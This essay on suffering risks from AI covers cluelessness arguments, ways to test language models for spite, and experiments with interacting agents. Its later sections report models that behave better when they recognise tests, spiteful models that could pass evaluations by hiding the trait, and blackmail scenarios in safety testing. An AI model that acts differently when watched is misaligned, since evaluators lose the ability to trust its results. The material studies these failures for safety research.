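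The disagreement matters because s-risk may rise before it falls as AI systems become better aligned. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an s-risk occurs in 0.1% of futures shaped by an indifferent AI system, 2% of those shaped by a nearly aligned one and 0.2% of those shaped by a well-aligned one. Research that shifts 10 percentage points of probability from "indifferent" to "nearly aligned" increases s-risk by 0.19 percentage points. Research that shifts the same amount from "nearly aligned" to "well aligned" reduces it by 0.18 percentage points. This is why "closeness to human values" is not an outcome-robust target for preventing s-risks.

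Research with a narrower target is less open to this objection. Byrnes gives the example of a researcher who works out what would happen if a cosmic ray flipped a bit in a computer, or if a programmer got a sign wrong. It is hard to see how fewer errors of this kind would make s-risks more likely. The remaining doubts are about implementation, such as whether publishing the results would encourage developers to try riskier designs.

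#### More futures in which something can go wrong

St Jules worries more broadly that AI safety work, including work on s-risks, also makes human extinction less likely. Humans who survive may then build a civilisation in which s-risks occur, some of them unrelated to AI.

Suppose humans have an 80% chance of keeping control of the future, and otherwise an AI system wipes them out. An s-risk follows in 2% of the futures under human control and 1% of the others, so its total probability is 1.8%. A safety project raises the chance of human control to 81% and changes nothing else. This raises the total probability of an s-risk to 1.81%, an increase of 0.01 percentage points.

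This effect is real in the example but easily offset. If the project also reduced the s-risk under human control from 2% to just under 1.99%, the total would be no higher than before. And if AI systems that wiped out humanity were more likely than humans to cause s-risks, the project would reduce the total even without that change. Nobody knows which is more likely to cause them. DiGiovanni gives this as an example of a failure of outcome robustness, because he considers it unclear whether humans or misaligned AI systems would do better at colonising space.

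General AI safety work makes human survival more likely, which has an uncertain effect on s-risks. S-risk researchers should therefore look for projects that reduce s-risks directly by enough to outweigh that effect. Someone who also values human survival for its own sake will count the extra survival as a benefit and worry less about its effect on s-risks.

#### Spreading the idea of sadism

Buhler applies the two tests to work against sadism, which he defines as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, at least in some contexts. He wrote the essay in 2024 and notes that it may not reflect his current views. Such work might aim to stop AI systems from acquiring sadistic preferences in training, or to keep sadistic people out of power.

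His main concern is implementation. Studying sadism draws attention to it, and some people may adopt sadistic attitudes or learn how a sadistic person could gain influence. The low starting probability makes this worse. If sadism has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing an s-risk, a perfect remedy lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000, whereas publicity could in principle raise it by more. An intervention can therefore be harmful on average even if it is more likely to help than to harm.

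Even a project that reduced sadism could fail the outcome test. Sadistic agents might also tend to destroy other agents or lose control of the future, so a less sadistic world could contain more powerful agents and more conflict between them. This second argument is much weaker than the first because it depends on a correlation that nobody has measured.

The worry about publicity can at least be studied. Buhler suggests looking for historical evidence on whether a trait becomes more common once it is well known, and running surveys or experiments. He also mentions that publicity could have the opposite effect by persuading people that sadism is horrible and helping some of them overcome it. Until there is evidence, researchers could focus on projects that need little publicity.

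Byrnes thinks that worries like these should not stop most technical safety research. A firefighter doesn't hesitate to hose a burning wall just because something unexpected might happen when it gets wet. He thinks only a comparably clear and specific danger should outweigh a clear and specific benefit. He proposes publishing work that is good on some reasonable views and harmful on none, and examining the rest case by case. St Jules suspects that very little work meets that standard.

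### The unawareness argument

Byrnes's rule lets people set vague consequences aside. DiGiovanni rejects this because consequences nobody has thought through may include the most important ones. DiGiovanni uses the term "unawareness" for not having conceived of many of an action's possible consequences. The term also covers outcomes that people have imagined only in outline, such as "a misaligned AI system takes over", which could describe futures of very different value.

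*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) is an academic forerunner of this argument. It argues that the indirect effects of actions are so important and so hard to understand that they threaten many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a version with three premises, which concerns impartial altruists, people who count everyone's welfare equally wherever and whenever they live.

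1. An impartial altruist is justified in preferring action A to action B only if there is reason to expect that A has better total consequences. More exactly, the altruist must expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up every consequence, would rate A higher. A rule of thumb in favour of A is not enough without a reason to think that it tracks those consequences.
2. If people understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no basis for expecting A to come out better than B, worse than B or equal to it. An exact number would be arbitrary in this situation, and so would a "best guess" at which action is better.
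3. People's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact this coarse.

It follows that nobody has an impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action to any other.

Much depends on the third premise, which DiGiovanni supports partly by pointing out that the possibilities people think of are a biased sample. People who like to act may think of more reasons in favour of acting, and everyone hears ideas from a particular group of friends and colleagues. The unknown considerations don't simply cancel out. For example, a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds may discover that the campaign could help a misaligned AI system gain human sympathy and take over. This should change the campaigner's view of what else might be undiscovered, but nobody knows by how much.

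He represents this ignorance with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Under the maximality rule, A is better than B only if A has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If A has the higher expected value under some distributions and B under others, they are incomparable. For instance, an intervention whose expected gain ranges from −0.1x to +0.2x across the set is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, and the two aren't equally good either. If they were, a small bonus would make the intervention better, but adding 0.01x still leaves a range from −0.09x to +0.21x, which includes both losses and gains.

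DiGiovanni uses the example of AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He considers four long-term outcomes: rule by misaligned AI, rule by benevolent humans, rule by malevolent humans, and everything else. To get the effect of the work, he multiplies the change in each outcome's probability by that outcome's value and adds the results. On his scale, the value of rule by misaligned AI is between 0 and 1.

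In one version, AI control lowers the probability of misaligned AI by 2 percentage points. It raises the probability of rule by benevolent humans by 1 point, rule by malevolent humans by 0.1 and everything else by 0.9. If misaligned AI has a value of 0.7, benevolent humans 2, malevolent humans −0.2 and everything else 0, the total effect is −0.014 + 0.02 − 0.0002 + 0 = +0.0058. If rule by benevolent humans is worth only 0.2, the effect falls to −0.0122. DiGiovanni also gets a negative total from two other changes.

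| What changes | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Value of rule by benevolent humans | 2.0: effect +0.0058 | 0.2: effect −0.0122 |
| Effect on the chance of rule by misaligned AI | falls by 0.5 points: effect +0.0005 | rises by 0.5 points: effect −0.0045 |
| Gain for benevolent humans when misaligned AI loses 0.2 points | 0.2 points: effect +0.0010 | 0.04 points, the rest going to other outcomes: effect −0.0003 |

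The top row is a failure of outcome robustness, and the other two are failures of implementation robustness. DiGiovanni made up the numbers and says this is the point, because he sees no reason to choose a narrower range. But almost any intervention can change sign if the ranges are wide enough. The example will persuade only readers who agree that, say, benevolent humans might produce a much worse future than misaligned AI.

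### Published replies

A competition for critiques of the argument drew 76 essays in 2026 (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The judges, Andreas Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, awarded $5,500 to three winners but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000, and the essays did not significantly change their minds.

Thornley's first-place *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026) accepts imprecise probabilities but argues that DiGiovanni's conclusion still does not follow. Suppose an altruist takes two probability distributions seriously. Action A has an expected value of 10 under the first and 0 under the second, B has 0 and 10, and C has 4 under both. Tossing a coin between A and B has an expected value of 5 under both distributions, so it beats C. The altruist is therefore justified in preferring at least one option to another,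 contrary to DiGiovanni's conclusion.

This is a good reply to the claim that no such preference is ever justified, but it helps little with real decisions. The altruist still has no reason to choose A over B. As Clifton objects in the judges' comments, an action can be best under one distribution and terrible under another. It's also hard to tell which actions to exclude. Thornley proposed comparing an action with close variants on either side of it, but a commenter under the essay, apparently Thornley himself, concedes that this test does not work.

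Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, criticizes the maximality rule in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. Under the rule, a single dissenting distribution in a large set turns a clear preference into no preference. Vinding proposes preferences that come in degrees. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges of expected value by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If an action's gain over doing nothing is between −0.1x and +0.2x, its score is 0.05x ÷ 0.15x, or one third. The score would be 1 if the range started at zero.

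A partial preference seems closer to how careful people reason about such cases, but the measure depends on boundaries that nobody can locate. If the lowest reasonable value of p is 0.40 instead of 0.45, the range becomes −0.2x to +0.2x and the score drops from one third to zero. Clifton calls the boundaries "hopelessly fuzzy". A commenter on the essay doubts that the set of distributions contains any usable information beyond whether they all agree. DiGiovanni, in *Should you go with your best guess?*, accepts that the maximality rule permits a counterintuitively wide variety of actions, but suspects the problem is the ambition to improve everything everywhere.

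Others deny that people's understanding is as poor as the third premise requires. West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats unawareness as a lack of time to work out the implications of known facts. In his model, people can estimate how much they are missing and keep thinking until it is unlikely to matter. The model fits some problems in bargaining theory, where researchers know the rules of the game and only have to work out the consequences. It fits digital suffering less well, because researchers don't know which computer programs can suffer and may be unable to work this out from known facts, however long they think.

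People have incomplete models of everyday decisions too, and few would call themselves clueless about those. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, finds it unclear at what point understanding becomes too coarse to trust a best guess. DiGiovanni replies that this happens when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks decisions about all future welfare are well past that point, because people understand the mechanisms poorly and have often discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions.

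This threshold makes sense, but it has to be applied to one intervention at a time. A history of reversals is good evidence against confidence in broad goals such as "make AI safer", but weaker evidence against confidence in a narrow measure such as checking a reward function for sign errors, which can cause harm in fewer ways that are easier to list. In a related objection, *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues that it is premature to treat the long-term effects of actions as a question nobody could ever reasonably answer, rather than one that is hard to answer. DiGiovanni's argument concerns what people are justified in believing now, so it could still hold despite this objection, but its conclusion might then be temporary.

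The pragmatic response is to carry on anyway. *A case for ignoring unawareness* (Crisford, 2026) begins with the idea that if the argument is right, people have no good reason to choose one action over another, so they may as well assume it is wrong. DiGiovanni replies that honesty and compassion would still give people reasons to act, and that people should follow those reasons if impartial altruism gives no guidance.

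### Whether s-risk work is especially vulnerable

DiGiovanni applies the argument to any very far-reaching set of values, not only to concern about s-risks. His main example is AI control, which most people support as a way to prevent human disempowerment. Even a donation that saves lives from malaria may have large and unknown effects on later generations. A critic who dismisses s-risk research because of unawareness therefore cannot recommend extinction-risk research for its long-term benefits.

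S-risk research may have a small advantage in outcome robustness, because people agree more about reducing extreme suffering than about whether a larger future population would be good. But this advantage applies only to the goal itself, and it disappears if the intervention also changes other things.

The two causes differ more in what remains if people set the far future aside. One proposed way to do so is bracketing, which means basing decisions only on the consequences about which they are not clueless. In an essay, the pseudonymous Impartial Partially defends a version that considers each person separately and favours an action that is better for someone and worse for nobody. DiGiovanni, commenting as a judge, praises the essay but doubts that the most plausible versions would give much guidance, since most actions help some future people and harm others.

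If bracketing does give guidance, it probably favours causes with near-term benefits. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, so preventing it is worthwhile even for people who care only about the next few decades. Manheim similarly says that concern about extinction doesn't require a commitment to the far future. The victims of an s-risk would mostly live much later, and many might be minds of a kind that does not exist yet. Unless a project to reduce s-risks also has nearer benefits, such as preventing cruel or reckless behaviour by AI systems in use today, the case for it rests almost entirely on long-term predictions that DiGiovanni says nobody can justify.

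## Whether tests on today's models can measure the risk

One way to depend less on long-range prediction is to study AI systems that already exist. If a training method makes today's language models spiteful, developers have some reason to avoid it in stronger ones. The objection that such work is too far from real systems runs:

1. An s-risk from conflict would involve AI systems far more capable than today's, with far more at stake.
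2. Nobody can simulate such a conflict faithfully.
3. People find out whether a test is any good by comparing its results with the outcomes it is supposed to predict.
4. So nobody can know whether a test on today's models predicts how the dangerous systems would behave.

Researchers can't check tests on today's models against real wars between AI systems, because there is no record of any. Car engineers also use stand-ins, but they can compare the damage to a crash-test dummy with injuries in real accidents.

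In *Measurement Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Mia Taylor (2024) concedes that researchers cannot simulate high-stakes conflict well enough to confirm that a measurement predicts behaviour in it, and may never be able to. Taylor is also "fairly uncertain" whether work on current models will transfer, and values the work partly for the skills researchers gain.

Taylor proposes checking the tests wherever possible, which is a reasonable response to the fourth step. A test that can't predict how a model behaves in next week's experiment shouldn't be trusted to predict how AGIs would behave in a war with each other, so ordinary experiments can at least eliminate bad tests. But a test that passes those experiments might still fail to predict what happens in such a war.

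### Properties that make an s-risk more likely

The agenda's first step is to look for s-risk-conducive properties, which would make a powerful AI system more likely to contribute to an s-risk. These properties fall into three groups.

Dangerous capabilities include acting autonomously and fighting on a large scale. Taylor leaves testing for these to organisations that already do it, such as METR. A system that fails METR's autonomy tests is unlikely to be able to start a conflict that its creators do not want.

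**Missing beneficial capabilities** are skills a system lacks that would help it avoid or calm a conflict. For instance, it might be unable to find an agreement that suits everyone or to design a bargaining safeguard such as a surrogate goal.

**Propensities** include tendencies to make large threats, escalate and punish harshly. Some propensities amount to goals. Taylor says a system has a goal if it chooses actions it believes will bring about some consequence, and does so across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training. By this standard, one spiteful answer is very weak evidence of a spiteful goal.

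Risk-seeking also belongs on the list. Suppose an agent can settle for 5 units of resources or fight for an even chance of 10 or nothing. Both options are worth 5 on average, so a risk-seeking agent would fight where a cautious one would settle, even if it wished no one harm.

Once a test exists, researchers can change one thing at a time and see whether the property it measures changes. They might tell a model to behave "strategically", reward it for beating an opponent, or add stories about spiteful people to its training data. These comparisons require less accuracy than absolute predictions, because a test may misjudge how spiteful two models are and still correctly identify the more spiteful one.

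More fundamentally, Taylor is unsure whether powerful AI systems are best described as pursuing goals at all. If they are not, a list built around preferences such as spite could omit the most important properties.

### Checking a test without the real event

The agenda proposes four checks on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared two methods of measuring whether a model registers that someone is testing it. One method looked for a signal in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In the other, a second language model read the answers and scored any sign of awareness from 0 to 3.

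In all six models, the internal signal distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. This means that it ranked a random test question as more test-like than a random ordinary conversation over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But its correlation with the written signs never exceeded 0.19. At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored zero for written signs, which left little variation for the internal signal to correlate with. Even so, researchers using only one of these methods could reach very different conclusions from those using only the other.

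When two methods give different results, Taylor suggests checking which better predicts behaviour in a new context. To measure spite, for example, researchers could give a model a questionnaire and a bargaining game, then see which result better predicts how it negotiates a contract.

Small changes in wording should not change a test's result much. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that wording mattered a lot when they asked models whether transcripts came from tests. On transcripts from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 answered "test" at most 5% of the time when asked about the motivation behind the exchange, but over 89% of the time when asked about its origin. A test of spite that uses one fixed wording could be just as sensitive to phrasing.

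The last check is to search for cases that a test gets wrong. The test might wrongly flag a model as spiteful for playing a villain in a story, or miss one that hides a ruinous clause in a contract.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adds two checks from laboratory practice. The first compares two samples of answers from an unchanged model, which should show no difference. The second trains models on increasing amounts of harmful advice to see how small a change the test can detect. The test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. An AI judge scored the answers, but most of the noise came from the models' own variability, so asking more questions would improve precision more than finding a better judge.

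Kaplan also argues that a judge's fixed biases largely cancel out when it scores the same model before and after a change. This makes the judge well suited to comparisons, but its scores can be consistent without measuring what they are meant to measure.

### A worked test for spite

Suppose an agent values an outcome at its own payoff minus s times the other agent's payoff. If s is zero, the agent is purely selfish, and a higher s means more spite. A tester offers the agent two outcomes, each listing the agent's payoff first.

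- (5, 5) is worth 5 − 5s to the agent.
- (4, 0) is worth 4 − 0s, or 4.

The agent prefers (4, 0) only if 4 > 5 − 5s, which means s is greater than 0.2. An agent that chooses (4, 0) gives up 1 unit to deprive the other of 5.

More choices narrow the estimate of s. An agent choosing between (5, 5) and (3, 0) switches at s = 0.4, so one that accepts (4, 0) but refuses (3, 0) has an s between 0.2 and 0.4. The tester should also offer (5, 5) against (4, 5). No value of s makes (4, 5) the better option, so a model that picks it has probably misread the question or answered at random.

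If the two agents will meet again, an agent without any spite could make the same choice to deter the other. Suppose the other agent has been taking more than its share, which leaves the first with 3 per round instead of 5. By choosing (4, 0) now, the first agent gives up 1 to punish it. If the other then shares fairly for one round, the first gains 2, so a purely selfish agent should punish if it thinks the chance of success is above one half. If fair sharing would last ten rounds, the gain is 20 and a chance above 5% is enough.

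The tester can separate the two by telling the agents that the game happens once, that they will never meet again and that nobody else will learn what happened. Punishment then has no future benefit. A selfish agent returns to (5, 5), while an agent with s above 0.2 still takes (4, 0).

Even a harmful choice in the one-shot game is not conclusive. The model may respond as if the game could be repeated, or it may have picked up a habit in repeated games. It may also interpret the task as an instruction from the tester to win. Versions of the game that state the aim explicitly would help rule out this last possibility.

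Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* describes how AI agents could be harsh in ways that their ordinary behavior would never reveal. Agents in training could learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If nobody betrays anyone, the punishment never happens, so training puts no pressure on the agents to make it milder, and a tester would have to stage a betrayal to find it.

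The charity wants AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, because an agent that never does so is easy to exploit. A test that counts every punishment as spite would encourage developers to remove this useful punishment too.

### Spite, sadism, vengefulness and punitiveness

Researchers need to separate four dispositions that can lead to similar behaviour.

- **Spite** is wanting to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself.
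- **Vengefulness** is spite towards agents that the system believes have wronged or harmed it.
- **Sadism** is wanting more suffering as an end in itself.
- **Punitiveness** is a tendency to impose or recommend disproportionately large punishments on wrongdoers, whatever the motive.

Buhler points out that a sadist has no reason to target something that has preferences but cannot feel, and may be happy to hurt someone who consents. Cases like these distinguish the motives. In the table, every choice is one-shot, and doing harm leaves the agent slightly worse off.

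| Potential victim | Agent with general spite | Agent that is only vengeful | Agent that is only sadistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that cannot feel and has done nothing wrong | harms it | leaves it alone | leaves it alone |
| Program that cannot feel and cheated the agent earlier | harms it | harms it | leaves it alone |
| Person who has done nothing wrong and objects | harms them | leaves them alone | harms them |
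| Person who has done nothing wrong and consents to pain | leaves them alone | leaves them alone | harms them |

As the third row shows, the (5, 5) and (4, 0) test may not distinguish a spiteful agent from a sadistic one when the other party is a person, because both may make the same choice. An agent can also be both, for example if it frustrates people's preferences because this makes them suffer. Buhler thinks the distinction matters in practice because some spite may protect an agent from bullying, so developers might want to remove sadism without removing all spite.

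Punitiveness requires a different test, because it concerns the size of a penalty. If a thief gains 10 from each theft and is caught half the time, a fine of 20 cancels the expected gain. A system that recommends 25 may be allowing a margin for error. One that recommends 2,000 is punitive, but the tester can't tell from the number alone whether the cause is vengefulness, sadism or a wrong estimate of how often thieves are caught. To remove deterrence as a reason for any fine, the tester could add that this thief can never steal again and that nobody will hear about the fine.

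### A formal model of propensities

Many tests of propensities report how often a model shows some behaviour on a set of questions, so the score depends heavily on which questions the set contains. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, tried to fix this with item response theory, a method that psychologists use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In a standard version, the probability of a correct answer is

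P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the probability rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts.

With a propensity, either too much or too little can lead to a bad answer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u, with an "ideal band" between them:

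P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the propensity. The factor A makes the probability equal to 1 in the middle of the band. The slope a is steeper for narrow bands, so that the probability stays close to one half at the band's limits.

In one of their examples, a model can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best. On a scale of risk aversion, the ideal band runs from −3 to 1. A model at −1, the middle of the band, chooses the second option. If the basic slope is 1, a more risk-averse model at +2 chooses it only about 17% of the time.

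The experiment covered four dimensions: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. Risk aversion is directly relevant to Taylor's list, but the experiment did not cover spite. GPT-4.1 assigned each question a band using written rubrics. Twelve language models then answered about 250 easy questions per dimension, first without special instructions and then under seven prompts that pushed them to varying degrees towards one extreme or the other.

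Prompting usually shifted the estimated propensities as intended. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and dimension, the correlation between the strength of the prompt and the estimate was at least 0.9. But for introversion, only four of the twelve models reached that level. Spite is also a social trait, so it might have the same problem. Without special instructions, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, which is strongly risk-seeking.

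In a harder test, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues checked whether the propensities helped to predict which questions a model would get right on other benchmarks. They trained a classifier on several existing benchmarks and tried it on one it had not seen. Adding information about propensities to information about capabilities improved the predictions slightly, raising AUROC by 0.019 on average and helping for 10 of 12 models. When the classifier had already seen other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

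Taylor asks for this kind of prediction in new contexts, though the new contexts here were mostly exams and reasoning puzzles. The results show that researchers can measure a propensity on a scale that carries over between tasks. They provide little evidence about bargaining, and a propensity that a system prompt creates may differ from one that a model acquires in training.

The formula could be useful for spite. The choice between (5, 5) and (4, 0) needs only an upper limit, because a kind agent and a selfish one would both choose (5, 5). A question about how to respond to a cheat would need both an upper and a lower limit, because an agent that never punishes is exploited and one that punishes too readily ruins the relationship.

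### Models that recognise tests

All these checks rely on models behaving the same way in tests as they do elsewhere. This may not hold for models with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell tests from real use.

Li and colleagues gave twelve models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real conversations or coding sessions. The models told them apart with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. A game with two numbered payoffs would probably be among the easiest tests to recognise. One problem with the measurement is that about 11% of the variation in scores for real transcripts came from which AI model had written them, which should have made no difference.

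It is unclear how much of this ability comes from model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and reported that the ability increased regularly with size. It excluded the Qwen family because those results looked anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen and found no uniform trend across 11 models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a tenfold increase in parameters raised AUROC by only about 0.07, while training a model to follow instructions raised it by 0.05 to 0.17. Heidari and colleagues also found that the internal signal became clearer after this kind of training and then changed little. Developers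 therefore cannot avoid the problem just by testing small models.

It is harmless for a model to recognise a test if this does not change its behaviour, but the evidence on whether it does is conflicting. Marius Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then misbehaved more and less often mentioned being tested, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Suppressing the features might also have disturbed the model in other ways. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

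Some people who test models have raised the objection from distance themselves. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios that gave it opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt murder and frame someone for a crime. It withheld the full results because, as it says in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real extreme situations. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess another leading model on similar grounds.

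However, Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Bharadwaj reports that the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found the opposite, that stated awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are. The results may differ partly because models respond to the kind of test they think they face. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that they were testing its abilities than when it reasoned that they were testing its boundaries. If different kinds of test shift behavior in opposite directions, the effects could cancel out in an average.

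Awareness of being tested could therefore bias a test of spite in either direction. A model might harm its opponent because it treats the game as a test of strategic skill, or hold back because it treats the game as a possible test of ethics.

The more dangerous error occurs when a spiteful model recognises the test and behaves well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of models are spiteful and that a test flags 60% of spiteful models and 5% of the others. If a model passes, the probability that it is spiteful falls from 5% to 2.2%. If most spiteful models recognise the test and behave well, so that it flags only 20% of them, the probability falls only to 4.2%, and passing provides almost no reassurance.

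Researchers can check for this problem but can't rule it out. Kaplan found that the questions that most resembled a test did not show less change after harmful training, but a model that recognised all the questions as tests equally well could have produced the same result.

### Dispositions that change after the test

A sound result can also go out of date. Kaplan cites work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

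Kaplan's own experiment shows that a model's reasoning setting can hide the effects of harmful training from tests. Kaplan trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and tested them for self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and compliance with harmful requests. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, one trained on 75% harmful advice behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice. Behaviour changed only when the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning turned off, behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose, closely matching measurements of the models' internal state.

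The model's reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it was not reasoning maliciously and then answering innocently. Reasoning seems to have overridden a disposition that was still there. A test of spite should therefore cover models with and without reasoning, because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. The experiment used two small models and deliberate harmful training, so it does not show how often this happens in commercial systems.

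Test results can also depend on a model's size. Kaplan notes that Chua and colleagues (2025) found much weaker effects of harmful medical advice in a model with 8 billion parameters than in one with 32 billion. If other harmful dispositions follow the same pattern, experiments on small models will underestimate them.

How much an early test can reveal also depends on how AI systems acquire goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two possibilities. If training is highly path-dependent, motivations that form early can become the system's final goals, so testing a partly trained model may detect spite while developers can still intervene. Otherwise, the final goals depend mainly on what training rewards and what neural networks learn most easily. An early test would then reveal little, and developers would do better to examine the reward itself.

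Researchers can look for signs of either pattern by repeating a test at several stages of training and in models of several sizes. If competitive training produced more spite than cooperative training at every stage and size, researchers would have a fairly good reason not to use it on the next, larger model. The comparison could still mislead them if the larger model were the first to strategically behave well during training.

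## What experiments with interacting AI agents have found

Most tests of a model's dispositions involve only that model, but a conflict needs at least two agents, and its course depends on how each responds to the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) ranks agential s-risks, those caused deliberately, among the largest in expectation, and considers making powerful AI systems more cooperative one of the most promising ways to reduce them. CLR's *2025 Plans* adds a practical reason to study groups of models: in a long interaction, models may draw each other into situations very unlike those in their safety training.

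### Why capable agents fail to agree

Clifton offers explanations for why two AI systems might fight even when both would prefer to divide what they want. Suppose A and B both want a stock of resources worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, but would lose 20 by fighting whether or not it wins. Each therefore expects 50 − 20 = 30 from a fight, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30.

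One cause is private information. Suppose B does not know how strong A is. A strong A would win 80% of the time and expect 60 from a fight, while a weak A would win 40% of the time and expect 20. If B offers slightly more than 60, A always accepts and B keeps almost 40. If B offers slightly more than 20, a weak A accepts and leaves B almost 80, but a strong A fights and B expects 0. If B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is strong, the low offer is worth about 0.7 × 80 = 56 to B, compared with almost 40 for the high offer, so B makes the low offer and accepts a 30% risk of war. A strong A can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would say the same.

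A commitment problem can cause a war even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, but next year A would win a fight 90% of the time. By then a fight would be worth 10 − 20 = −10 to B, so A could demand everything and B would do no better by resisting. An even split that lasted would give each of them 50. But B has no reason to believe A will stick to it, so it fights now for an expected 30.

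Agents can also make incompatible demands. If A and B are dividing 100 and A has already committed to accepting no less than 60, B does better to take 40 than to fight and get 30. Both therefore have a reason to commit early. If both commit to 60 at the same time, no division satisfies them and they fight.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that such failures come from the agents' incentives, not from a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not fix them. The power to make binding commitments would help agents keep an agreement, but it is also dangerous. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. It made retaliation more credible by leaving little chance to stop a launch, even one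 that began in error.

### The cooperative AI agenda and its list of risks

Research on these problems in AI became better defined in 2020. Clifton published an agenda on cooperation and conflict between transformative AI systems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, proposed cooperative AI as a field that would cover problems of every size, from driving on a busy road to keeping the peace.

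Hammond and colleagues sort the ways in which groups of AI agents can fail into three kinds.

| Failure | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal choose actions that do not fit together |
| Conflict | Agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete |

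One experiment demonstrated miscoordination between two copies of GPT-3.5, one fine-tuned on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones. Both were meant to let an emergency vehicle through, but one yielded to the right and the other to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Collusion has probably happened outside the laboratory. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms around 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, which suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

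Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, because more capable agents may pursue their own interests more effectively.

Their definition of conflict is broad enough to cover wars, lawsuits and the overfishing of a lake, so researchers can find a lot of conflict in this sense without any agent threatening or wishing to harm another.

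### Sharing a lake

GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether language models can share a resource without destroying it. In one version, the agents share a lake that holds up to 100 units of fish. Each round, every agent privately decides how many units to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses a version without communication, a run lasts at most 12 rounds and the stock collapses if it falls below 5 units. Each agent is instructed to maximise its own long-run harvest. In the original game, the agents can also negotiate between rounds.

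If five agents each take 10 of the lake's 100 fish per round, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so the agents can catch 600 fish in 12 rounds. If they take 12 each, the lake recovers to only 80 fish, then 40, and they empty it in the third round. Their total catch is then only 160, an outcome even a selfish agent should want to avoid.

According to Hammond and colleagues, even the most advanced of the 15 models in the original study sustained the resource only 54% of the time. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term consequences of extraction, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that the larger closed models survived more often. The original results therefore seem to measure ability more than greed, but the evidence on whether better models solve the problem is mixed.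 *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and capable models failed even when they had nothing to lose by coordinating.

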